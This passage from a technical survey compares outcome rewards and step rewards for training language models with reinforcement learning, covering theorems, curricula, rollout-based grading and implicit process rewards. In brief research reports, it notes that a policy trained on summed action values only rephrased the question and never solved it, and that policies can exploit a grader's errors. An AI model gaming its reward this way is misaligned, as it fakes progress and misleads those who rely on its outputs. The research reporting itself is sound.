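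The lock is also harder than mathematics in other ways. It has only one correct code, while a maths problem often has many valid solutions. Its codes are arbitrary, so opening one lock doesn't help with the next. A model that learns to factorise a polynomial can use the skill again, so training on easier problems can raise $p$ on harder ones, much as smaller maps helped in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment. In mathematics, a model can also reach a correct answer through wrong steps, as in the parity puzzle where two mistakes cancelled, which makes successes more common but less informative.

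Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study training on checked outcomes for problems that combine several simpler operations. They prove that a model can learn efficiently when correct intermediate steps give it a clear advantage. Without that advantage, training may settle on an inferior combination of operations. In some cases, which happens depends on the quality of the starting model. This fits the table, where the same problem can be easy or infeasible depending on how good the model already is.

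### When wrong steps can be corrected

A model that writes out its reasoning can go back and fix mistakes, which the all-success rule does not account for. Suppose the model gets each of 20 steps right only half the time, but notices 90% of its mistakes and redoes the step each time it notices one. Each step then ends up right with probability $0.5/(0.5 + 0.05)$, or about 91%. The whole attempt succeeds about once in 7 tries, compared with about once in a million without corrections.

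Being able to redo a step helps little unless the model can notice its mistakes. Turning back the dials of a combination lock doesn't help someone open it if the lock gives no feedback until every dial is right. In mathematics there are often easy ways to notice an error, such as substituting a solution back into the equation. A model that checks its work this way is in effect giving itself step rewards, but it must first have learned how to check. An outside verifier can also check the steps, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* studies backtracking when that verifier makes mistakes.

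Correction also weakens the link between the steps and the outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models that write out their thoughts before predicting whether an outcome is correct. If the validity of the steps nearly determines the outcome, as it often does in mathematics, then thoughts that lead to accurate predictions must contain information about which steps are valid. This guarantee weakens as the link loosens. Once a model can repair its mistakes, a wrong line no longer implies a wrong answer, and an outcome reward of 1 also reinforces the wrong lines in a successful attempt. Step rewards that mark each line on its own instead penalise an attempt for mistakes the model later fixed.

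## Learning the steps by reinforcement learning on final answers

If some of a model's attempts reach the right answer, it can learn steps that nobody has shown it. Training then makes the steps in those attempts more likely. Whether this works depends on how often early attempts succeed and on whether the successful ones contain steps worth repeating.

### Rare successes and small gradients

Policy gradient methods are the usual way to train a language model on outcome rewards. The simplest, REINFORCE, samples an attempt $\tau$, observes its reward $R(\tau)$ and changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

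$$\eta\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. An attempt with reward 1 becomes more likely, and an attempt with reward 0 changes nothing.

Suppose, as with the combination lock, that an attempt earns a reward only if all $T$ steps are right, and that each step is independently right with probability $q$. The attempt then succeeds with probability $q^T$. For 20 steps, this is about 0.12 if $q = 0.9$ and about one in a million if $q = 0.5$.

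The average update shrinks along with the success rate. If one parameter $\theta$ controls every step through $q = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, the gradient of the success rate is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\, q^T = T\, q^T (1 - q).$$

With 20 steps, the gradient is 0.24 at $q = 0.9$ and about 0.00001 at $q = 0.5$, roughly 25,000 times smaller. It also shrinks as $q$ approaches 1, because there is little left to learn. It is largest when about 38% of attempts succeed.

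Progress therefore starts slowly and then speeds up. If training followed this average gradient exactly, going from $q = 0.5$ to $0.6$ would take about 95% of the time needed to reach 0.95. Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of attempts, which makes the start even harder because a batch with no successes leaves the model unchanged.

### Checking each step as the model writes it

With step rewards, a learner that can check each step before writing the next can keep the correct steps and retry only the one that failed. The expected numbers of tries for each step then add up instead of multiplying. If each try at a step has a 50% chance of being correct, the learner needs two tries per step on average, or 40 for all 20 steps, instead of about a million complete attempts.

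Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this for a simplified language model. Each question has one correct response of $N$ tokens, and each token has $k$ possible values. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ from a starting model that guesses at random, the number of reward queries that suffices is on the order of

$$\frac{k^N + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2} \ \text{ with outcome rewards}, \qquad \frac{Nk + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2} \ \text{ with step rewards},$$

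leaving out logarithms. Here $\gamma$ measures how clearly the correct next token stands out from the others in the features the model uses. For 128 tokens with 32 possible values each, $k^N$ is about $10^{193}$ and $Nk$ is 4,096.

A better starting model needs fewer attempts with either outcome rewards or step rewards. With outcome rewards, the number of attempts depends on how likely the model is to write the whole response correctly, whereas with step rewards the model only has to continue a correct beginning with the right next token. A model that gets each of 128 tokens right 80% of the time writes the whole response correctly about once in 2.5 trillion attempts, but it rarely needs more than a few tries at any one token.

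The step rewards in this theorem come from a perfect checker, which someone would have to build. The other remedies keep the outcome reward and make successes more common.

### Easy examples in the training data

A model that solves a 20-step problem once in a million attempts may solve a two-step version once in four. If both versions use the same kind of step, training on the short one also raises $q$ for the long one.

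*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses this on a graph task. The input lists the edges of two separate chains of $n$ vertices, followed by a starting vertex on one of them. The model must name the last vertex of that chain. It may write other vertices first, and the attempt ends when it writes the last vertex of either chain. The reward is 1 if that vertex is on the right chain and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the model wrote before it.

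Under a standard conjecture about circuits, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for all chain lengths in a single step. A one-layer Transformer can solve it by writing vertices one at a time. From each vertex it can step forward along the chain, step backward or switch to the other chain. The direct route is to step forward every time. But a model that mostly steps backward, occasionally steps forward and almost never switches chains also eventually reaches the right vertex, so the reward alone does not favour the direct route.

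Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that policy gradient finds the direct route if a large enough share $c$ of the training questions are easy, starting within a fixed distance of the end. After training time of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$, the model steps forward with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ from every vertex, including those farther from the end than any starting point in training. If every training question instead starts at least a fixed fraction of $n$ from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time exponential in $n$.

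The trouble with distant starting points is not a lack of rewards, because a model that wanders at random ends on the right chain half the time. As in parity, the rewards arrive but contain almost no information. The proof tracks long jumps, which are moves that change the distance to the end by two or more. After a long jump, the attempt is equally likely to finish on either chain. If $h$ is the probability of at least one long jump and $S_0$ is the success rate without any, the overall success rate is

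$$(1 - h)\,S_0 + \tfrac12 h.$$

Suppose each move has a 20% chance of being a long jump. From two steps away, an attempt has at most a 64% chance of avoiding long jumps. That chance falls to about 1% from 20 steps away and about one in five billion from 100 steps away. The success rate is then almost exactly one half, and a small change in how often the model steps forward has practically no effect on it.

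The positive result depends heavily on two assumptions. First, the model must start out somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, so training strengthens an existing tendency. Second, the initial weights treat all vertices alike, so the same three probabilities (forward, backward and switch) apply everywhere. A model that learns to step forward near the end therefore learns to do so at the beginning too. This is not guaranteed in ordinary networks, although Ran-Milo and colleagues saw the same pattern in small Transformers that started from random weights and learned from sampled attempts.

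They also trained language models to solve systems of arithmetic equations, again rewarding only the final answer (and the required format). A problem's level reflects how much reasoning it takes. The table gives accuracy on the hardest level:

| Starting model | Hardest level | Trained on that level only | Trained on all levels | Trained on easier levels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model | 15 | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% (levels 1–10) |
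| A model pre-trained on worked solutions to easier problems | 20 | 43.2% | 84.8% | 78.7% (levels 1–17) |

The models did better on the test after training on easier problems than after training on problems like those in the test. Variety does not explain the difference, because easy problems still helped when the number of levels and the share of hardest problems were held fixed. But models trained only on the hardest level still solved about half of the problems at that level, so the experiments show a large advantage from easier problems, not the near-total failure that the theorem predicts for long chains.

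Easy examples also have to require the right skill. Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned large maps with the help of smaller ones that had five branches of five nodes, but maps with five branches of only two nodes did not help. The model could solve those by looking up a single connection, so it never learned to go back and try another branch. Suitable examples are hard to identify in advance, but picking them out may not be necessary. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed the useful maps with two kinds that had failed on their own, the model still learned the large maps. A model trained only on the maps with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the large ones.

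### Smooth and abrupt progress

How quickly a model moves from easy problems to hard ones depends on the gaps in difficulty between them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a one-layer Transformer. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on answers that a program can check. The prompt contains a starting state, which is one of $d$ possible states, and a list of $L$ operations to apply in order. The model writes the state after each operation and earns a reward if the final state is right.

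A frozen part of the network already knows how to apply any single operation. Training only has to teach the attention which operation comes next. Let $\Delta$ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. For most of training, Huang and colleagues show that the success rate is close to $\Delta^L$, apart from lucky guesses, and that the gradient is proportional to

$$\Delta^L (1 - \Delta).$$

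This has the same form as the gradient in the one-parameter example, except that they divide it by the number of steps.

Longer problems are harder because more steps have to go right and because the model spreads its attention over more operations at each step. If the model weights the right operation 40 times as heavily as each of the others, that operation gets 91% of the attention in a list of 5, 74% in a list of 15 and 54% in a list of 35. So $\Delta$ itself is smaller on longer problems.

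At the start of training, attention is spread evenly. If the list is shorter than a constant $C$ that depends on the frozen part, policy gradient learns the task from outcome rewards alone. On lists longer than $2C$, no operation gets enough attention for the frozen part to apply it reliably. The model's output is then nearly random, and the gradient is exponentially small in $L$. Step labels with teacher forcing still work on much longer lists, because every step has its own feedback.

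Training on a mixture of lengths can get past this limit. On short problems, the attention learns to pick the right operation, which also makes longer problems more tractable, and no one has to schedule the order. Suppose each length in the mixture is $R$ times the one before. When $R$ is large, the model masters one length and then makes no visible progress on the next for a long time, because the shorter problems now give only a weak gradient and the model still almost never solves the longer ones. Once it starts to solve them, it masters them quickly. When $R$ is small, the model starts to improve on the next length while the current one still gives a strong gradient.

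The wait between lengths grows like $d^{\,C-1}$ for large gaps and at most like

$$d^{\,\frac{CR}{C+R} - 1}$$

for small ones, leaving out factors that both cases share. With $C = 6$ and $R = 3$, for example, the exponent falls from 5 to 1.

In a small-scale test with 96 states, policy gradient learned lists of 5 operations but made almost no progress on lists of 15 or 45 when trained on each length separately. When lengths 5, 15 and 45 were mixed together, progress on each length carried over to the next. When only 5 and 35 were mixed, the success rate on lists of 35 stayed near zero.

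Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained language models to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when they trained it only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When they trained it only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 updates. When the training mixture included every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on the longer lengths improved one after another. When it included only three-, six- and nine-digit numbers, training went through a long plateau and nine-digit accuracy stayed at zero.

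A larger model behaved similarly, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the hardest problems in its widely spaced mixture were also much harder. That mixture went up to 18 digits, while the closely spaced one stopped at ten.

### Making rare demonstrations common

In these experiments, the steps came from the model's own attempts. The training data may instead contain some worked solutions, but too few for the model to write out the steps by default. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* studies this case with the parity of all $d$ switches. A share $p$ of the training examples are long, giving the running parity after every switch, and the rest are short, giving only the answer.

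The model learns the long examples easily, as the theorems on step labels predict, and learns nothing useful from the short ones. It also learns how common each kind is, so when it samples its output at random, it writes a correct long solution with probability $p$ and a short guess otherwise. Half of the guesses are right, so its accuracy is $(1 + p)/2$.

At test time, however, models often use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each point. A long solution always begins with the value of the first switch, and a short guess matches that value half the time. So the most likely first token is the value of the first switch, with probability $(1+p)/2$. After writing it, the model continues with a long solution with probability

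$$\frac{p}{(1+p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

and otherwise stops. Continuing is the more likely choice only if $p$ is greater than 1/3. Below that threshold, the model always reports the value of the first switch as its answer and is right half the time, even though it knows how to solve the problem.

Reinforcement learning fixes this quickly. The theorem uses a method called STaR, which samples attempts, keeps those that earn a reward and trains on them. Among the attempts it keeps, the long share is

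$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

Each round therefore doubles the odds of a long solution. Starting from 1%, the share of long solutions rises to 2%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9%, 24.4% and then 39.3%. The sixth round takes the share above the threshold, and greedy decoding goes from guessing to perfect accuracy. If only one solution in 10,000 is long at the start, reaching the threshold takes 13 rounds.

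The reward in the theorem checks the entire output, so it is more informative than a reward for the final answer alone. But if the model's long solutions are always correct, both rewards accept the same attempts, and the calculation is unchanged. In experiments with 50 switches and a 25% share of long examples, training with a reward for the final answer alone also worked in most cases. After 12.8 million examples of next-token training, greedy decoding was still at chance accuracy. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% after comparatively few attempts.

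The same reasoning applies whenever a model has two ways of answering. If one succeeds with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$, each round multiplies the odds of the first by $a/b$. For parity this ratio is only 2, because a guess is right half the time. When the task is to multiply two five-digit numbers, a guess is almost never right, so in this idealised calculation a single round would remove nearly all the short answers. This also explains why responses grow longer during training, since longer responses are right more often, even though the reward does not favour length itself.

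The model has to learn the running parity from the long examples, which are step labels, because reinforcement learning did not discover it here. The share of long examples can be small, but if it shrinks exponentially with $d$, the proof no longer guarantees efficient learning. When reinforcement learning started too early in the parity experiments, responses sometimes grew longer without becoming accurate. On seven-digit multiplication with 10% long examples, the model never learned the long solutions, so reinforcement learning could not amplify them.

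### What the starting model must already contain

All of these results require a starting model that sometimes gets things right. Foster and colleagues measure this with their coverage number, defined as

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^\star$ is the best policy that does not stray too far from it.

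Their lower bound on the number of sampled responses comes from a problem with one good response, which the starting model rarely produces. The learner can keep sampling until that response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ tries, or it can search exponentially many parameter settings for one that makes the response likely.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few reward queries and a number of samples polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$. It draws many responses from the starting model but queries the reward only for those that differ enough from the responses already scored. It then uses a reward estimate to choose among further samples. A good starting model thus narrows the search to responses worth considering.

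If we also assume, roughly, that the best policy has a simple form token by token, the model needs only to cover the right next token, as with step rewards. This assumption lets the learner restart from partial responses and estimate how promising they are, even though the reward still comes only at the end. With 20 steps and a 50% chance of getting each one right, the coverage falls from about a million to 2.

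Without such structure, a model can fail to learn some parts of a task while improving on others. In an experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the questions came from 32 clusters, and on four of these the starting model had a probability below $10^{-12}$ of writing the correct 128-token response. Training on outcome rewards raised accuracy on many of the other clusters but left it at zero on these four, as expected with only about 128,000 attempts per cluster. Step rewards raised accuracy on the four clusters.

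Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, more supervised training does not easily solve this problem. If there are too few labelled examples, the starting model can be no better than random on the questions that still need improvement, while enough examples bring the model to the target error and leave reinforcement learning little to add. They contrast this with Jia and colleagues' result that a learner can recover useful step rewards from a modest number of total rewards. Even with an accurate reward function, a learner may have to try exponentially many responses to find one that scores well.

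This barrier is consistent with the results on easy examples. The hard questions there use the same steps as the easy ones, whereas the 32 clusters here lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so what the model learns about one transfers only partly to the others.

Ordinary pre-training may provide better coverage than its usual measure of success suggests. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask how often the source of the training text produces a response that the trained model is at least $N$ times less likely to write. If this is rare, and the source often produces good responses, then drawing about $N$ samples from the model and keeping the best one works well.

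The standard training loss can be a poor measure of coverage. Suppose one response in 1,000 is of a kind that never appeared in the training data, and the model gives it probability zero. A standard measure of the gap between the model and the source of its data is infinite in this case, even though the model covers 99.9% of responses. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it closes this gap, and without the same dependence on the length of the text. In one of their experiments, coverage got worse late in training while the gap kept shrinking, so the model with the lowest loss is not always the best one to start from. Their theorems are about picking the best of several samples, and Chen and colleagues note that the role of coverage in policy gradient training is less well understood.

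### What takes the place of step labels

Each result depends on a different source of successful attempts:

| Result | What replaces step labels for the hard problems | What the model can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | easy examples | step forward slightly more often than backward |
| Huang and colleagues | problems of closely spaced lengths | apply any single operation |
| *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* | a small share of worked solutions | write a correct long solution some of the time |
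| Foster and colleagues | a capable starting model | write a good response about once in $C_{\text{cov}}$ attempts |

These ingredients are partly interchangeable. Training on worked solutions can produce a capable starting model, and training on easy examples can make a weaker model capable enough for harder problems. But easy examples help only if the model can solve some of them and the hard problems use the same steps. Training a model on a problem it never solves therefore requires related problems it sometimes solves, a few worked solutions, or a way to grade individual steps.

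## Computing step rewards from sampled continuations

If a learner can restart an attempt from any point, it can continue from there many times and count how often the final answer is right. A program that checks only final answers is then enough to grade every step. Restarting is easy with a language model, which only needs to be given the question and the text so far.

### Grading a step by its continuations

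Suppose a model samples ten continuations, or rollouts, after the second step of a solution, and six reach the right answer. It then adds the original third step and samples ten more, nine of which do. The third step seems to have raised the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. If only two of ten continuations succeed after the fourth step, that step was probably a mistake.

These numbers give two possible step rewards. Let $\mu$ be the policy that writes the continuations. Its value $V^\mu(s)$ is the average reward still to come when $\mu$ continues from state $s$. The action value $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the same average when the next step is $a$ and $\mu$ takes over afterwards. The advantage is the difference,

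$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s).$$

The third step has an action value of 0.9 and an advantage of $+0.3$, while the fourth has an action value of 0.2 and an advantage of $-0.7$.

The best-known early method, *Math-Shepherd* (2023), uses action values. It samples eight continuations after each step and labels the step with either the share that succeed (a "soft" label) or 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise (a "hard" label). A grader trained on these labels can then score new solutions without further sampling. Reinforcement learning with this grader raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on school mathematics problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder competition problems.

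### Why advantages preserve the best policy

Jia and colleagues prove that a learner can use the advantage of any policy $\mu$ as its step reward without changing which policy is best. The proof rests on the performance difference lemma, published by Kakade and Langford in 2002. The advantage of a step is its immediate reward plus the average change in value:

$$A^\mu(s_h,a_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_h + V^\mu(s_{h+1}) - V^\mu(s_h) \mid s_h, a_h\big].$$

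Now add up the advantages along a trajectory written by another policy $\pi$. On average, the value of each state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The value after the last step is zero. Only the rewards and the starting value remain, and the starting value is $J(\mu)$, the average total that $\mu$ earns. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

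Since $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest total reward. Fitting step rewards to total scores, with no rollouts, can also shift credit between neighbouring steps without changing which policy is best.

The theorem holds even for a $\mu$ whose continuations never succeed. Every advantage before the last step is then zero and the last one equals the outcome reward, so the learner learns from the outcome reward alone.

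In practice the advantages are estimates. Let $\eta$ be their typical (root-mean-square) error on the data used to fit them, and suppose the learner finds a policy within $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ of the best one for the estimated rewards. Its true loss is then at most

$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\eta + \varepsilon_{\text{alg}},$$

where $C$ is the state-action coverage of the policy that those data cover worst. (The published theorem has the mean squared error in place of $\eta$, but the proof gives its square root.) With 20 steps, $C = 4$ and a typical error of 0.01, the first term is already 0.8 on a scale where the largest total is 1. If the state is the whole text, $C$ can be astronomically large.

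### Why summed action values can mislead

Jia and colleagues also show that action values do not have this property. We can recast their two-step counterexample as a mathematics problem with two solution methods. The learner first picks a method and then finishes either carefully or carelessly. Method A always works with a careful finish and never with a careless one. Method B works 2/3 of the time with a careful finish and 1/2 with a careless one.

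The policy $\mu$ that generates the continuations picks method A and always finishes carelessly. A careless finish never succeeds after method A and succeeds half the time after method B, so under $\mu$ the first step has an action value of 0 for A and 1/2 for B.

| Attempt | True success rate | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
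| A, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| B, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| B, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A learner that maximises summed action values picks method B with a careful finish, which succeeds 2/3 of the time. Method A always succeeds, so this choice lowers the success rate by 1/3. The summed advantages equal the true success rates here because $J(\mu) = 0$.

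Adding action values is misleading because each one predicts the final result, so the sum counts the same success repeatedly. After method B, the sum includes the 1/2 that $\mu$ would have achieved and then the full 2/3 that the learner achieves. The second advantage is only $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$, the learner's improvement over $\mu$.

Counting the same chance of success at every step also rewards padding. If the chance is 0.9, a step that restates the question leaves it at 0.9, which adds 0.9 to the summed action values and nothing to the summed advantages. When Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used action values from a strong model as rewards in *Rewarding Progress*, the trained policy only rephrased the question and never solved it.

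Multiplying action values across steps causes a similar problem. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that graders trained on continuations picked better solutions when they used only the last step's score than when they used the product of all the steps' scores or the lowest one.

Action values and advantages rank the possible next steps from the same point identically, since subtracting $V^\mu(s)$ lowers every action value by the same amount. Advantages help only if the learner looks ahead. At the first step, method B has an advantage of 1/2 and method A has 0, so a learner that took the step with the highest advantage would make the same mistake.

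### Which policy should write the continuations

The theorem allows any $\mu$ but doesn't indicate which one makes learning fast. Setlur and colleagues argue that it should differ from the policy being trained, and they call it the prover. They add the prover's advantages to the outcome reward, so the policy gradient update for each step becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\,\big(Q^\pi(s_h,a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\big),$$

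where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the advantages.

If the policy $\pi$ is its own prover, $A^\pi$ has the same average effect on the update as $Q^\pi$, so the whole update is on average $1+\alpha$ times the ordinary one. This is because the probabilities of the possible steps add up to 1, so subtracting $V^\pi(s_h)$ from every step's action value does not change the average update. Extra continuations could still make the estimated update less noisy, but they would not change its average direction.

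A very weak prover fails from everywhere, so its advantages are close to zero. A very strong one succeeds from everywhere, including after a bad step, so its advantages are close to zero too. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with best-of-$K$ provers, which sample $K$ continuations and keep the best. If one continuation succeeds with probability $q$, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose $q$ is 0.20 after a good step and 0.05 after a bad one:

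| $K$ | Success after good step | Success after bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In a simplified theoretical setting, a policy improves faster when the prover's advantages vary more among the steps the policy might take, provided the prover does not disagree too strongly with the policy about which steps are good. A prover can meet both conditions even if it is weaker than the policy it helps train.

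The condition on disagreement matters because this update credits each step only with its own advantage, whereas Jia and colleagues' theorem is about maximising the sum. In the example with two methods, if $\alpha = 1$ and the policy has already learned to finish carefully, method A scores $1 + 0$ and method B scores $2/3 + 1/2$, so training pushes the policy towards B, the worse method. The careless prover ranks the methods in the opposite order from the policy, which is the kind of disagreement the condition limits.

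Setlur and colleagues tested their approach on competition mathematics with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They trained graders to predict the prover's advantages. One use was beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. This was more than 8% more accurate than having a grader of final answers pick among complete solutions, and it needed 1.5 to 5 times less computation to reach the same accuracy. Best-of-4 provers worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the larger model itself.

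In reinforcement learning, adding the predicted advantages to outcome rewards raised the accuracy of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and the models reached the same accuracy about six times faster. Earlier attempts with automatically labelled steps had gained only 1–2%. The smallest model was the best prover for both models, even though the policies being trained soon outperformed it.

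### What the continuations cost

Grading steps by sampling continuations requires no human step labels, but it does require many samples. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80. Zhang and colleagues collected six to eight solutions for each of about 500,000 questions and sampled eight continuations from each step. If those solutions averaged ten steps, they required at least 240 million continuations.

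The resulting grades are still rough. In the example at the start of this section, the success rate rose from six in ten to nine in ten, but the standard error of that 0.3 gain is about 0.18, so the gain could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a change from 0.50 to 0.55 takes around 1,600 continuations at each point. Setlur and colleagues found it better to grade more solutions roughly when the sampling budget was small, and to grade each step more accurately when it was large.

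Rare success makes this worse. If one continuation in 1,000 succeeds, eight continuations have a 99.2% chance of all failing, and the step gets a grade of zero whether it is good or bad. This happened to the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tried on their large maps. For the 20-step combination lock, a policy that chooses at random needs about half a million continuations after a correct first step to see one success, and that success already reveals the whole code. Sampling continuations helps a learner assign credit for its successes only if it already succeeds sometimes.

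One way to use fewer samples is to look only for the first mistake. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, does this by binary search. In a wrong solution with 16 steps, the method first samples continuations after step 8. If any of them reach the correct answer, it searches the second half for the mistake, and otherwise the first half. This takes four checks instead of 16. The search can go wrong if the model recovers from an early mistake, or if it fails to reach the correct answer from correct steps.

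Training a grader to predict the results reduces the sampling needed later, but the policy can learn to exploit the grader's errors. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies those errors. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes rewards computed directly from continuations and outcomes as less open to such exploitation.

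### Implicit step rewards

It is also possible to get step rewards from a grader trained only on whole solutions, without sampling continuations for each step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, build the grader from two language models, a trained one $\pi_\theta$ and a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It scores a complete solution $y$ by

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

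and training adjusts $\pi_\theta$ so that solutions with right answers score higher than those with wrong ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns this score into a sum with one term per token. Adding the terms for the tokens in one step gives that step's reward.

The running total after step $t$ has a precise meaning:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, y_{\le t}\big].$$

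Here $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the trained model's probability for $y$ to the reference model's. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's continuations adds up the trained model's probabilities for all possible continuations, which total 1, so only the ratio for the text written so far remains. So $q_t$ is a kind of average score over continuations, computed without sampling them, and each step reward is the change in $q_t$, much like an advantage.

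The average $q_t$ approaches the ordinary mean as $\beta$ grows and the best possible score as $\beta$ shrinks. Suppose right answers score 1 more than wrong ones, and a step raises the reference model's success rate from 10% to 90%. The ordinary mean rises by 0.8, but with $\beta = 0.05$, the value used in the experiments, $q_t$ rises by only 0.11. The identity holds for any two language models, however badly trained, so it guarantees useful step rewards only if the grader scores complete solutions correctly, including those it wasn't trained on.

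These rewards were better at choosing among complete solutions to competition problems than Yuan, Li and colleagues' reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*. Collecting the step labels for that reimplementation took about 39 times as much computation as training a grader on outcomes. Adding those labels to the implicit grader's training did not improve it further.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use the same idea during reinforcement learning. They keep updating the grader on the outcomes of new attempts and combine its step rewards with the outcome reward. A 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 15.1% on several reasoning benchmarks compared with the same model before reinforcement learning. This comparison does not separate the effect of the step rewards from that of the outcome reward.

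Implicit rewards are much worse at finding mistakes. ProcessBench tests whether a grader can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score, out of 100, is high only if the grader does well on both wrong and correct solutions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compares several methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The implicit grader scored 41.5 after training on 197,000 attempts with outcome labels, while a grader based on *SCAN* (2025), a method for removing noise from continuation labels, scored 61.7.

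The paper's own method scored 77.7 with only 3,200 outcome-labelled attempts, and 85.2 with a version of the model built for longer reasoning. Its grader writes a check of each step before judging the whole attempt, and receives a reward only if that final judgement is right. *StepWiser* (2025) also trains a grader by reinforcement learning, but rewards its judgement of each step, using labels derived from sampled continuations.

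### Useful steps and valid steps

A grade computed from sampled continuations measures how much a step helps the policy that writes them, not whether the step is correct. A valid substitution can get a low grade if it leads to an integral that the model cannot solve, and an arithmetic slip can get a good grade if the model usually corrects it. The same step can also get different grades from different models.

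Hard labels are especially likely to mark a wrong step as correct, because one successful continuation is enough, and the risk grows with the number of continuations sampled. If the model recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, that step has a 19% chance of being labelled correct with four continuations and a 96% chance with 64. With four continuations, *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels agreed with human judgements 86% of the time.

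Zhang and colleagues compared graders trained on labels from continuations, from a language model asked to judge each step, and from people:

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Accuracy when picking one of 8 solutions | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

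Continuation labels were slightly better than human labels for picking solutions with right answers, but none of the graders beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Continuation labels were much worse for finding mistakes, even though the human labels covered less than a third as many solutions.

The difference is largest for solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A grader trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data found the wrong step in 3.8% of these solutions, while one trained on human labels found it in 38.2%.

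Setlur and colleagues think graders should reward usefulness rather than correctness, since a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds an answer. Zhang and colleagues want a grader to judge whether the current step is correct, regardless of what follows. The choice depends on the grader's purpose. Useful but invalid steps can help a policy learn to reach right answers, but someone who relies on the argument itself needs valid steps.

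Zhang and colleagues found that continuations can still help assess validity when combined with a language model judge. They kept only the solutions for which both methods located the mistake in the same place, which was about 40% of the data in one experiment. The 7-billion-parameter grader they trained on the filtered data scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

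## Experiments with language models

Experiments with language models can't test the theorems directly because, unlike the networks that Wies and colleagues trained on parity, these models have already been trained on many worked solutions. Researchers can only measure how much feedback about steps improves on what a language model has already learned, and the improvement depends heavily on what they use the feedback for.

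### Similar answers, different reasoning

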